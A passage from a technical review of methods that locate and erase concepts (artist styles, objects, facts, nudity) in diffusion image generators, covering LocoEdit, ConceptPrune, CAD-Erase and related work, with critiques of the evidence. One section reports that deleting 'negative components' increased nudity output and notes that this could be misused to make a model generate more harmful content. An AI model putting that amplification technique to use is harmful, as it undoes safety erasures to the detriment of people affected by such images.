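Each candidate requires $N$ complete pictures. With ten prompts, the search in SD-XL at $m=3$ generates 680 pictures instead of 547,400.

The restriction would matter if a style depended on layers that are far apart. Suppose layers 4 and 9 can each supply Van Gogh's style without the other. Swapping the prompt in those two layers would remove the style, but LocoGen never tests this pair. The smallest window that covers both runs from layer 4 to layer 9, so editing it would change four layers unnecessarily. A U-Net could plausibly work like this, because it has connections that carry image features from the down blocks straight to the up blocks. Basu and colleagues don't compare their windows with sets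 of separate layers, even in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where testing all 120 pairs would be feasible.

Their appendix also shows that they chose $m$ less systematically than the algorithm suggests. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they started at layer 8, widened the window from one layer to nine, and saw that the CLIP-Score hardly fell further after two. For the other models, they searched near the same share of layers. That share is two of 16, or about nine layers in SD-XL, but they settled on three or five.

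### The sites in five models

The table gives the first layer of each window that Basu and colleagues found:

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts | Window size $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| SD-XL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 | 3 or 5 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 22 | 12 or 16 | 3 | 6 or 12 | 3 |

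The paper gives conflicting window sizes for two models. For SD-XL, the main text gives $m=3$ for style and facts and $m=5$ for objects. A figure caption agrees on style but gives $m=5$ for facts, and the appendix gives $m=5$ for the whole model. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the main text gives $m=2$ for style, while the caption and the appendix both give $m=3$. The broad result holds either way, since even five layers are only 7% of SD-XL's 70. But the conflict matters to anyone repeating an edit, because a window that is too small would leave part of the style in place.

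OpenJourney, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, has the same sites as the original. Basu and colleagues conclude that the location depends more on the architecture than on the training or fine-tuning data. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a similar U-Net but different sites for objects and facts, and Basu and colleagues suggest that its different text encoder may be responsible. But inherited weights explain these results at least as well as architecture does, because OpenJourney started from version 1.5's weights and light fine-tuning may have left the sites unchanged.

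In DeepFloyd, the controlling layer varies within each attribute. Monet's style depends on layer 16 and Van Gogh's on layer 12, while the British monarch depends on layer 6 and the US president on layer 12. Basu and colleagues describe these locations as dependent on the prompt, but their examples suggest that the concept determines the layer, because three different prompts with Van Gogh's name (a house, women in a field and a tree) all lead to layer 12. A developer could still use such a layer to erase one artist, but would have to repeat the search for the next.

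### What "layer 8" refers to

The numbering is a further source of uncertainty. In its list for SD-XL, the appendix numbers whole cross-attention layers from 0 to 69. The lists for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and OpenJourney number the key and value matrices separately, from 0 to 31. "Layer 8, $m=2$" in Stable Diffusion 1.5 could therefore mean three different things:

| Reading | Matrices in the window | Place in the U-Net |
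|---|---|---|
| Whole layers, counted from 1 | 4 | first and second cross-attention layers of the up blocks |
| Whole layers, counted from 0 | 4 | second and third cross-attention layers of the up blocks |
| Matrices, numbered as in the list | 2 | first cross-attention layer of the third down block |

The first reading fits best with the choice of $m$, since a window that starts at layer 8 of 16 can span nine layers only if the numbering begins at 1. The windows that start at an odd number also suggest that the numbers refer to whole layers. If they referred to single matrices, the window for facts in Stable Diffusion 2.1 would begin with a layer's value matrix and leave out its key matrix. But the SD-XL list is numbered from 0, so the evidence is mixed, and it is worth checking how the code numbers the layers before editing "layer 8".

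For SD-XL, the list does give the location if the search used the same layer numbers. Layers 15 to 19, for objects, are in the last down block, and layers 45 to 47, for style, are in the first up block, so the site for objects comes earlier in the U-Net. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has the same order, with objects at layer 6 and style at layer 8. This order makes sense if the network determines a picture's content before its style, but in Stable Diffusion 2.1 both attributes start at the same layer.

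### What the human study confirmed

Basu and colleagues used CLIP-Scores to find the sites, so they also asked people to check them. Five evaluators compared 132 pairs of pictures, 33 for each model except DeepFloyd. Each model's pairs came from 11 prompts, one of them listed twice, with three pictures each. The original was always on the left and the picture with the swapped prompt on the right. Evaluators rated how far the style, object or fact had changed, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (as much as possible).

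The headline result is a verification rate of 92.58%. This counts every rating above 1, including a 2, as confirmation. The full distribution is less impressive:

| Group | Rating 2 or more (%) | 3 or more (%) | 4 or more (%) | 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90.28 | 63.61 | 37.50 | 13.89 |
| Objects | 92.22 | 81.11 | 62.22 | 39.44 |
| Facts | 100.00 | 95.83 | 86.67 | 59.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.76 | 82.42 | 57.58 | 32.73 |
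| OpenJourney | 96.36 | 83.03 | 62.42 | 38.79 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 87.27 | 61.82 | 43.03 | 13.33 |
| SD-XL | 90.91 | 69.70 | 49.70 | 31.52 |

Of the 660 ratings, 53% were at least 4 and 29% were 5. The swap almost always changed the right thing to some degree, and it usually replaced one president or monarch with another. For style, the attribute that matters most for living artists, fewer than 40% of ratings were at least 4. Some of the style evidently reaches the picture through layers outside the window.

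The study has no control pairs, such as pictures made by swapping the prompt in a randomly chosen window. Evaluators knew which picture was the modified one, and for style they had to judge whether it had "decreased", so some would probably have given a 2 to a pair with no real difference. Nobody asked them whether the rest of the picture had stayed the same. They rated pictures made with the temporary swap, so the study doesn't show how well a permanent edit of the same layers works.

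### LocoEdit turns the swap into new weights

LocoEdit is meant to make the swap permanent. After the edit, the chosen layers receive the user's prompt like every other layer, but they should respond to "Van Gogh" as they previously responded to "painting".

The user writes $N$ prompts with the concept, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and a matching prompt without it for each, such as "a house in the style of a painting". Let $k_i$ be the text encoder's vector for "Gogh", the last subject token, in the $i$-th prompt, and $k_i^*$ the vector for "painting" in its counterpart. For the key matrix $W$ of each layer in the window, LocoEdit solves

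$$\min_{W'}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W'k_i-Wk_i^*\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W'-W\rVert^2$$

and it does the same for the value matrix. This is TIME's closed-form edit with $v_i=Wk_i^*$, so the same formula gives the solution.

Unlike TIME, LocoEdit changes only the layers in the window. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, that means four matrices instead of 32, if the site numbers refer to whole layers. In SD-XL, a three-layer window has six of the 140 matrices. LocoEdit also maps only one token per prompt, while TIME maps every token of the source prompt.

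Basu and colleagues set $\lambda=0.01$ for all models. For a single pair, the edited matrix moves the target's output a fraction $\lVert k\rVert^2/(\lambda+\lVert k\rVert^2)$ of the way to the desired one. If $\lVert k\rVert^2$ were 500, the fraction would be 99.998%. The penalty therefore barely restrains the edit for the target or anything that overlaps with it. Since LocoEdit has no list of concepts to protect, its specificity has to come from leaving most layers unedited.

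Even a perfect solution doesn't reproduce the swap, because LocoGen replaces all 77 token vectors in the chosen layers, while LocoEdit fits the matrices to the vector of "Gogh" alone. In "a house in the style of Van Gogh", the edit affects the 68 end-of-text and padding tokens after the name only as far as their vectors overlap with that of "Gogh", and LocoEdit has no step like MACE's to correct such tokens. LocoEdit may therefore be unable to edit a site well even when the site passes LocoGen's test.

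### What the edits achieved

In sample pictures from the four models other than DeepFloyd, the edits removed Van Gogh's characteristic brushstrokes. They also removed the swirling patterns in the sky in some pictures from OpenJourney, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL. Basu and colleagues measured the CLIP-Score for each attribute. In all four models, the score fell for styles and objects and rose for updated facts. The drop for styles was larger in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney than in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL, while the rise for facts was similar in all four.

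They compared LocoEdit with three earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Target | LocoEdit's result in the comparison |
|---|---|
| Styles | about as good as DiffQuickFix, Concept Ablation and ESD |
| Objects | slightly worse than these methods |
| Facts | better than DiffQuickFix (the other two don't edit facts) |

They attribute the weaker result for objects to LocoEdit changing certain features of an object instead of replacing the whole object, which they consider enough to remove what is trademarked about it. This is a reasonable defence for Snoopy, if the result is a dog that no longer looks like Snoopy. But the CLIP-Score doesn't measure whether the features that disappeared are the protected ones, and the defence doesn't apply to "cat", which has no trademark.

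This comparison omits TIME and UCE, although they apply the same kind of formula to the same kind of matrices. The paper uses only a few sample pictures to compare LocoEdit with editing all layers, so it has no scores that separate the benefit of a well-chosen window from that of the formula.

In Stable Diffusion 2.1 too, causal tracing had pointed to the first self-attention layer of the text encoder. Yet when Basu and colleagues edited that layer with DiffQuickFix, some edits failed, mainly those of facts such as who the British monarch or the US president is. LocoEdit handled these cases better. The evidence is again a few sample pictures, but it shows that a layer can stand out clearly in causal tracing and still be a poor place to edit.

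To look for side effects, they generated pictures for 320 everyday prompts that place each of COCO's 80 objects in four locations (beach, forest, city and house):

| Model | CLIP-Score after a style edit | CLIP-Score after an object edit |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.04 | 30.04 |
| DiffQuickFix | 29.61 | 29.32 |
| LocoEdit | 29.99 | 29.40 |

LocoEdit has almost no effect on these prompts after a style edit, and it does slightly better than DiffQuickFix in both columns. But this is a weak test of specificity because none of the prompts names an artist. When Orgad and colleagues tested TIME, the same kind of score hardly changed even though the edits badly damaged neighbouring concepts. Because LocoEdit uses such a small penalty and no protected list, Monet is the obvious concept to check after an edit of Van Gogh, and these prompts don't test it.

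### Why the edit fails on DeepFloyd

LocoGen found sites in DeepFloyd, but editing them made prompts for Van Gogh's style produce images without recognisable content. Edits of objects and facts had similar results.

Basu and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder. CLIP passes information only forward, so in "a house in the style of Van Gogh" its vectors for "house" and "style" contain nothing about the artist, and "Gogh" is the first token whose vector can combine the whole phrase. DeepFloyd uses T5, where every token attends to all the others, so the vectors for "house" and for any words after the name can also contain information about Van Gogh. The paper's plot of attention in T5's last layer confirms that tokens exchange information in both directions. Mapping only the last subject token leaves the information about the concept in other tokens unchanged. Mapping every token might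 remove it all, but Basu and colleagues warn that the model could lose a great deal of other information, since this would also overwrite the prompt's description of the house.

The encoders do differ, but less than this account suggests. CLIP also spreads a concept to later tokens, as the experiments with puppies and glasses showed, and LocoEdit still works with CLIP.

The explanation also doesn't fit the kind of failure observed. If the edit had missed most of the copies, DeepFloyd should still draw a house in Van Gogh's style. Its pictures are broken instead, which suggests that the edit did too much. The fixed value of $\lambda$ may suit the length of CLIP's token vectors but not that of T5's. T5's vectors for different words in a prompt may also overlap more, in which case editing "Gogh" would change the other words too. DeepFloyd also differs from the other models in working on pixels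 and using several U-Nets. Measuring the overlaps and trying several values of $\lambda$ could easily narrow down the cause.

### LocoEdit on newer generators

The original prompt swap needs token vectors that stay the same from layer to layer, but the joint attention in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5) changes them. For these two models, *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* therefore replaces LocoGen's search with zero-ablation, which means switching off a component to see what disappears. The comparison also covers two sizes of Infinity, an autoregressive generator that builds a picture from coarse to fine instead of removing noise.

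The test used ten styles and the object classes from UnlearnCanvas. LLaVA, a vision-language model, judged whether each picture showed the requested style or object. On 89 pictures where two human raters agreed that the intended style was present, LLaVA recognised it in 84. But it often fails to find the requested style in pictures from unedited models, so the erasure figures need a baseline. In the table, the unedited "style missing" figures are 100 minus LLaVA's accuracy on those pictures, and all figures are percentages:

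| Model | Style missing: unedited | LocoEdit | UCE | Objects recognised: unedited | after LocoEdit's style edit | after UCE's style edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 | 37.9 | 41.5 | 61.8 | 94.3 | 84.6 | 83.5 |
| FLUX | 68.2 | 66.5 | 67.4 | 95.3 | 83.4 | 76.6 |
| Infinity-2B | 61.2 | 81.3 | 68.6 | 95.6 | 62.5 | 74.3 |
| Infinity-8B | 36.8 | 80.1 | 76.8 | 96.4 | 63.5 | 68.7 |

On FLUX, there is no sign that either method erases styles, because LLaVA fails to detect the style just as often in unedited pictures. On SD3.5, LocoEdit raises that failure rate by less than four points over the unedited model. LocoEdit also erases objects poorly on these two models. The target object was missing from 38% of pictures on SD3.5 and 36% on FLUX, compared with 84% and 87% for UCE.

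On Infinity, LocoEdit instead beat UCE, removing the target object in 86% of pictures with the smaller model and 89% with the larger one, against 72% and 75% for UCE. It was also ahead on styles, but it did more damage. After it removed a style, LLaVA recognised the objects in fewer than two thirds of the pictures, down from about 96%. Some of the apparent erasure may therefore be due to lower picture quality.

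These results also bear on the DeepFloyd failure, because Infinity's text encoder, Flan-T5, attends in both directions like DeepFloyd's. If the test kept LocoEdit's mapping of the last subject token, the edit can remove a concept even with such an encoder. The heavy damage to other content could be a milder form of the DeepFloyd failure.

The team that ran this comparison was also testing its own rival method, which replaces the layer between the text encoder and the generator, and the adapted search for SD3.5 and FLUX may not show LocoEdit at its best. Finding the layers took only 100 to 400 seconds per model, and each edit took half a second or less. When the team removed ten styles one after another, LocoEdit and UCE both deteriorated sharply, because each new edit started from weights that earlier edits had distorted. Solving for all ten at once worked better, so a developer who receives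 removal requests over time would do better to keep the original weights and recompute the combined edit from them.

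## Locating a concept in neurons and individual weights

LocoEdit rewrites whole key and value matrices, although Van Gogh's style may depend on only a small part of each. Each number that a matrix outputs is a neuron with its own row of weights. Some methods search for the neurons or individual weights that a concept depends on, then set the ones they find to zero.

### Switching off neurons in the LocoGen layers

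Basu and colleagues tried this in Stable Diffusion 1.5, in the cross-attention layers that their prompt swap had picked out for style. They took prompts with an artist's name, such as "painting of olive trees in the style of Van Gogh", and copies without the name. For each prompt, they multiplied the vector of the last subject token by the key or value matrix, which gives 1,280 neuron values. They then computed a z-score for each neuron, which compares its average in the two groups with how much it varies within them. The usual formula is

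$$z=\frac{\bar a_1-\bar a_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/N_1+s_2^2/N_2}}$$

where $\bar a$ is a group's average, $s$ its standard deviation and $N$ its number of prompts. Suppose there are eight prompts in each group. A neuron that averages 2 with the name and 1 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.5, has a z-score of 4. One that averages 5 and 3 with a standard deviation of 4 has a z-score of only 1, although its average changes by twice as much.

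For six artists, Basu and colleagues ranked the neurons by the size of their z-scores and set the top 30, 50 or 100 to zero during generation. The CLIP-Score between the pictures and "style of [artist]" fell, and more of the style disappeared as they switched off more neurons. The pictures also got worse, which they attribute to neurons that also carry other visual attributes. They show the scores only as a bar chart and the loss of quality only in sample pictures, so it's hard to say how much quality is lost for a given reduction in style.

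The prompts used to rank the neurons include the test prompts, so the results don't show how well the choice of neurons generalizes to new prompts. The ranking also compares prompts that name an artist with prompts that don't, so, like the noise in causal tracing, it can pick out neurons that respond to any painter's name.

A developer could switch off a neuron permanently by setting its 768 weights to zero. This edit is less selective than LocoEdit's because it disables the neuron for every token in every prompt.

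### ConceptPrune: deleting single weights in the feed-forward layers

*ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) searches the U-Net's 16 feed-forward layers instead. Each layer has two matrices with a nonlinear step between them. The first produces a list of hidden values at each image position, and the second, $W$, combines them into the layer's output. ConceptPrune deletes individual weights from $W$.

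It takes its score from Wanda, a method for making language models smaller:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert h_j\rVert$$

Here $h_j$ collects hidden value $j$ over all prompts and image positions. Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores because the model hardly uses them. ConceptPrune deletes high-scoring weights that seem tied to the concept:

1. Run the model on prompts such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and on matching prompts such as "a cat", with the same starting noise.
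2. At each denoising step, compute every weight's score for both sets of prompts.
3. Mark a weight as "skilled" if it is in the top 2% of its row for the Van Gogh prompts and scores higher there than for the plain ones.
4. Set to zero every weight marked in the first ten of the 50 steps.

Suppose a hidden value has a norm of 4 when a prompt for a cat includes Van Gogh's name and 2 when it doesn't. A weight of 0.5 on that value scores 2.0 with the name and 1.0 without it, so ConceptPrune deletes the weight if 2.0 is in the top 2% of scores in its row. A weight of −2 on another hidden value, with norms of 1.5 and 1.6, scores 3.0 and 3.2. ConceptPrune keeps this weight because its score is not higher with the name.

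Since $|W_{ij}|$ is the same in both scores, the comparison depends only on the norm of the hidden value, and any increase passes. Even a rise from 1.60 to 1.61 is enough, so ConceptPrune can delete weights used mainly for other concepts.

Chavhan and colleagues found that the skilled weights make up less than 3% of those they considered, or about 0.12% of the model. Selecting up to 2% of the weights at each of ten steps could have produced a total of 20%, so the method must select many of the same weights at successive steps. In sample pictures, deleting the weights that scored higher without Van Gogh's name in the prompt removed the object and left the style.

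In their own tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the number of I2P prompts that produced nudity fell from 796 to 47. After they erased one of ten everyday objects, a classifier still recognised it in 1.8% of pictures on average, and its accuracy on the other nine was 80.4%. But erasing the English springer, a dog breed, also removed a few related breeds. Deleting "male" or "female" weights to change the gender of people in 35 professions worked 87% of the time, but sometimes the person disappeared.

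### Estimating what each weight contributes

The ConceptPrune score measures how much a weight is used, but a heavily used weight may have little effect on the concept. Component Attribution for Diffusion Models (CAD) instead estimates the effect of deleting each weight. Nguyen, Phan and Doan introduced CAD in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) and presented it at NeurIPS in 2025.

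Let $J$ be a number that measures how strongly the model produces the concept. CAD assumes that each weight makes a separate contribution to $J$ and that these contributions add up. One way to find them is to delete random sets of weights many times and fit a linear model to the results. Earlier work on image classifiers needed 100,000 such trials to explain a single prediction, which would take far too long with a diffusion model. CAD uses a first-order approximation instead:

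$$J(w)-J(w\text{ with }w_i=0)\approx w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

One forward and backward pass gives the derivatives for all weights. If a weight is 0.5 and its derivative is 0.2, its score is 0.1, so deleting it should lower $J$ by 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues call such a weight a positive component. If the derivative were −0.2, the weight would be a negative component, and deleting it should raise $J$ by 0.1.

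For erasure, they define $J$ as the squared distance between two noise predictions, one with an empty prompt and one with the concept's name:

$$J=\mathbb E\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

If $J$ were zero, adding the name would not change the picture. The erasure method CAD-Erase sets the weights with the highest positive scores to zero.

To check the approximation, Nguyen and colleagues deleted 1,000 random sets of weights and found that the predicted changes in $J$ correlated well with the actual ones. This is an easier test than erasure, because CAD-Erase deletes the most influential weights together, which is when a straight-line estimate is least reliable. For example, if $J=w^2$ and $w=1$, the formula predicts a drop of 2, but deleting the weight lowers $J$ by only 1.

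### Erasing with positive components

Nguyen and colleagues tested CAD-Erase on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the same ten object classes as Chavhan and colleagues and deleting 0.1% of the components. The table averages their results over the ten erasures:

| Method | Erased object recognised (%) | Other nine objects recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| ConceptPrune | 13.3 | 66.0 |
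| CAD-Erase | 1.8 | 71.2 |
| UCE | 3.3 | 78.9 |

CAD-Erase beats ConceptPrune in both columns. UCE, which doesn't search for a location, erases almost as well and leaves the other objects intact. ConceptPrune does much worse here than in its developers' own tests. One possible reason is that Nguyen and colleagues had to choose a value for a setting that is in the method's code but that *ConceptPrune* doesn't describe. The setting controls how many of the early steps must mark a weight before the method deletes it.

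To erase nudity, CAD-Erase deleted 0.075% of the components. NudeNet's detections on the I2P prompts fell from 798 to 43, compared with 62 for ConceptPrune and 229 for UCE. If we leave out feet, bellies and armpits, ConceptPrune has fewer detections than CAD-Erase, with 23 compared with 28, and the unedited model has 404. The CLIP-Score on COCO captions hardly changed, falling from 31.32 to 31.30.

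The method also works to some extent on newer models. Deleting at most 0.03% of the parameters lowered the detections from 748 to 95 in SD-XL and from 514 to 157 in SD3.5. In SD3.5, the CLIP-Score fell from 32.08 to 30.63.

### Amplifying with negative components

Deleting negative components should make a concept appear more often. To find them, Nguyen and colleagues defined $J$ as minus the ordinary training loss on five photographs of an object. The classifier recognised 7.2% of the cassette players drawn by Stable Diffusion 1.4 before the deletion and 27.6% after it. The rate for chain saws rose from 69.0% to 98.2% and the rate for churches from 76.2% to 93.8%, while accuracy on other classes fell by four percentage points or less.

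The same method increased nudity detections from 798 to 991, so someone with the model's files could use it to make the model generate more harmful content. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the increase was much smaller, from 761 to 786.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these weights suppress knowledge the model already has. A simpler explanation is that choosing deletions that lower the training loss on five photographs is a crude form of training on those photographs, which could improve the pictures even if no weight had the role of suppressing cassette players. The positive and negative lists also come from different definitions of $J$, so they aren't two ends of one ranking.

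### Why CAD and causal tracing give different pictures

Causal tracing found layers throughout the U-Net that could each restore a concept. Nguyen and colleagues instead propose that a concept is localised in a small number of parameters, and that deleting them leaves other concepts unaffected.

The two findings are compatible, because "localised" here means that the weights are few, not that they are close together. CAD-Erase limits how many weights it deletes from each row of each linear layer, so the deletions tend to be spread over many layers. The experiments also differ in that tracing tests whether a layer is sufficient for the concept, while CAD tests whether certain weights are necessary for it. Tracing also doesn't test for parts of the network that suppress a concept.

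The claim that other concepts are unaffected is only partly true, since recognition of the other objects fell by seven points. How much they suffer also depends on where the deleted weights are:

| Where CAD-Erase deletes weights | Erased object recognised (%) | Other nine objects recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | 1.8 | 71.2 |
| Self-attention | 5.3 | 58.0 |
| Cross-attention | 25.4 | 42.3 |
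| Residual blocks | 19.0 | 20.9 |

Nguyen and colleagues infer that many concepts share the weights outside the feed-forward layers, which would explain why deleting cross-attention weights works badly. Yet UCE edits the same key and value matrices with almost no damage to the other objects, so the kind of edit matters as well as the location.

### Cost and damage compared

| | LocoGen neuron test | ConceptPrune | CAD-Erase |
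|---|---|---|---|
| Unit located | one output of a key or value matrix | one weight in a feed-forward layer's second matrix | one weight, usually in a feed-forward layer |
| Amount switched off | 30, 50 or 100 of 1,280 neurons | about 0.1% of the model's weights | 0.1% of components for objects, 0.075% for nudity |
| Time to erase an object | not reported | 230 seconds | 66 seconds |
| Memory | not reported | 4.0 GB | 8.2 GB |
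| Damage to other concepts | lower image quality, no figures | 12 points on other objects | 7 points on other objects |

Nguyen and colleagues measured the times, memory use and damage to other objects in their tests, where UCE took nine seconds to erase an object. The neuron test should take little compute once the layers are known, because ranking the neurons doesn't require generating pictures.

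A small edit can still do a lot of damage. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, tested ConceptPrune while developing a rival method. They erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked five other artists, including Monet and Picasso. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector failed to find the style or object that the prompt asked for:

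| Method | Van Gogh missing | Other artists missing | Everyday objects missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| UCE | 43.5 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5 | 39.2 | 0.9 |
| ESD | 90.0 | 37.0 | 0.7 |

Li, Liu and colleagues found that ConceptPrune changed 0.09% of the parameters and ESD changed 76% when erasing another concept. Despite this difference, the two methods did about the same damage to images in other artists' styles, and images of everyday objects were almost unaffected.

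ConceptPrune did far worse on Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer, where it lowered the CLIP-Score on everyday captions from 25.37 to 15.16. This suggests that the pictures no longer matched their prompts. Li, Liu and colleagues had adapted the method to this model, so their adaptation may have caused part of the failure. CAD-Erase did much less damage to SD3.5, so deleting weights doesn't necessarily ruin a transformer.

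### When one neuron serves several concepts

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Such neurons limit these edits because setting a neuron to zero removes its contribution to every concept that uses it.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. "Van Gogh" gives them the values (2, 1) and "Monet" gives them (−1, 2), so both neurons contribute to both styles. Switching off the first neuron leaves (0, 1) for Van Gogh and (0, 2) for Monet, which changes Monet but only partly removes Van Gogh. Switching off both neurons erases both styles. But the two vectors are orthogonal, so an edit that removes the direction (2, 1) would erase Van Gogh completely and leave Monet unchanged. A closed-form edit can do this because it works with directions, whereas switching off neurons can only remove whole coordinates. Deleting single weights allows finer changes, but one weight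 can also contribute to several concepts.

CAD's results for artists fit this explanation. Rembrandt and Caravaggio have similar styles, and erasing one could also change the other. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some components serve both. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) adds that a concept depends more on the directions of neurons' weight vectors than on their lengths. Rotating each neuron's vector independently in the cross-attention matrices badly degraded the pictures, so the angles between the vectors seem to matter too.

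Some later methods still search for concepts in neurons. Li, Liu and colleagues describe NeurErase, which switches off neurons in the value matrices during early denoising steps, and Forget-It-All, which scores the same feed-forward weights as ConceptPrune.

Other methods use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) uses one to isolate the features specific to a concept and switch them off. In *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), Xiahou, Qin and colleagues argue that searches like ConceptPrune's are too coarse because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts. They suppress the target concept's features in one cross-attention block, then train the block to produce the corrected output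 so that the finished model doesn't need the autoencoder.

These features don't guarantee precise erasure either. When Li, Liu and colleagues erased Van Gogh with SAeUron, another method that uses a sparse autoencoder, the five everyday objects they checked disappeared from every picture.

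## Whether the located site is the best place to edit

Even if an edit at the located site removes Van Gogh's style, the same edit might work just as well somewhere else. To test this, researchers can make equally strong edits at other sites as a control, then compare how much of the concept disappears and how much else changes. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues point out that many studies check a location only by editing it. Such a check doesn't show whether the site was necessary or whether another site would have been better.

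Basu and colleagues ran two direct controls in image generators, one for DiffQuickFix and one for LocoEdit.

### DiffQuickFix in each layer of the text encoder

DiffQuickFix edits the first self-attention layer (layer 0) of the CLIP text encoder, where tracing had found the only causal state. Basu and colleagues also tried the edit in the other eleven self-attention layers, for styles, objects and facts. They measured the CLIP-Score between the pictures and the concept's name, and only the edit in layer 0 lowered it. After edits in the other layers, the sample pictures looked much like the unedited model's.

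Among the image studies, this is the best evidence that tracing can find a good place to edit, since the first of twelve layers stood out in both tests. But both tests replace that layer's output at the same token, so anything that makes this output unusually influential will show up in both. In tracing, the name is noisy and the layer's output is replaced with its clean output for "Gogh", while in the edit, the name is clean and the output is replaced with the layer's output for "painting". A change in the first layer may be especially influential because it has eleven more blocks in which to spread to later tokens.

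The agreement is also weaker in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where Basu and colleagues saw some DiffQuickFix edits of facts fail at the traced layer.

The edits may not have been equally strong in all twelve layers. The closed-form edit falls further short of its target when the input's squared length is small compared with $\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, the edit gets 90% of the way to its target for an input with a squared length of 9, but only 20% for a squared length of 0.25. If the inputs are shorter in later layers, the same $\lambda$ makes the edit weaker there. Tuning $\lambda$ for each layer, or checking that every edit reaches its target, would rule this out.

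An edit that only copies an output may do little in a late layer even if it reaches its target, as the comparison with ReFACT suggested. The control therefore shows that layer 0 is the best self-attention layer for this kind of edit, but not that the encoder stores the concept there.

The control also measures only how well the edit erases the target concept, and a different layer might erase slightly less but do much less harm to other concepts. This is plausible because Lee, Kim and Hwang found that pushing the first block's output towards random vectors badly damaged everyday pictures.

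### LocoEdit in a few layers or in all of them

For the second control, Basu and colleagues compared applying LocoEdit only to the layers that LocoGen had found with applying it to every cross-attention layer. They conclude that editing only the found layers is better. Their evidence is one figure with sample images of objects and facts, in which editing every layer sometimes gives the wrong result. The figure has no scores and no examples of styles.

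This comparison changes the number of layers as well as their location. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the all-layer edit changes 32 matrices and the local one probably changes four. If the all-layer edit fails because it changes too much, any two layers might do as well as the two chosen with LocoGen. Basu and colleagues also used $\lambda=0.01$ for all models because it gave the best editing results, and a setting that suits four matrices may be too strong for 32. Editing every layer can work, since UCE edits them all and still erases objects with little damage to others.

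A more informative control would edit the same number of layers elsewhere in the model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 15 windows of two adjacent cross-attention layers, leaving 14 others to try. If editing LocoGen's window erased the concept best, or erased it equally well with less damage, the search would have proved useful. Zarei and colleagues' test of five chosen transformer blocks also lacks this control.

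A failed edit is also hard to interpret without such a control. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar and colleagues tested LocoEdit on newer generators. They switched off key and value projections to choose which layers to edit, and selected layers 18 to 20 in SD3.5 and layers 1 to 3 in FLUX. Editing those layers hardly removed any styles. The search may have picked the wrong layers, or LocoEdit may not suit these models whichever layers are edited. Repeating the edit in other layers would help to separate the two explanations.

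Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of four layer types comes closer to a proper control, because it measures both the erasure and the damage. But they used their attribution scores to choose the weights in every layer type, so the test doesn't compare those weights with randomly chosen ones.

### A test with 652 facts

Hase and colleagues ran a much more thorough test on language models in 2023. They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and picked 652 facts that it completes correctly, such as the country of the Autonomous University of Madrid. For each fact, they compared the causal tracing result at a layer with the success of an edit at the same layer.

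They measured the tracing effect as the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored the MLPs of five adjacent layers. In the earlier Space Needle example, noise lowered the probability by 0.922, so recovering 0.399 would be a tracing effect of about 0.43.

Hase and colleagues made the edits with ROME, which Meng and colleagues had designed based on their own tracing results. ROME changes one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen answer, here a false one such as "Sweden". Hase and colleagues measured success as a share of the largest possible increase in that answer's probability. An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.97 achieves 0.95 out of a possible 0.98, or about 97%. They tried edits at nine layers, from the first to the last.

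Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to change at that layer. The correlation between tracing effect and ease of editing was −0.13 there and close to zero at most other layers, whereas it should be positive if tracing showed where to edit.

They also tested how well the tracing effect and the choice of layer predict success across all the edits:

| Information used to predict edit success | Variation explained (%) |
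|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6 |
| Choice of layer | 94.7 |
| Both | 94.8 |

Some layers are better than others for editing facts in general, but tracing a fact is almost no help in choosing where to edit it. Many of the 652 facts had their strongest tracing effect in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME and a related method can change facts by editing layers 4 to 9.

Meng and colleagues had missed this because they compared averages over many facts, and these were highest in the early to middle layers for both tracing and editing. The twelve-layer control for DiffQuickFix also uses averages, so it can't show whether editing another layer would work better for a particular artist or object.

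### Is the test too easy for ROME?

One objection is that ROME succeeds too often for the test to be informative. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results in the last layer.

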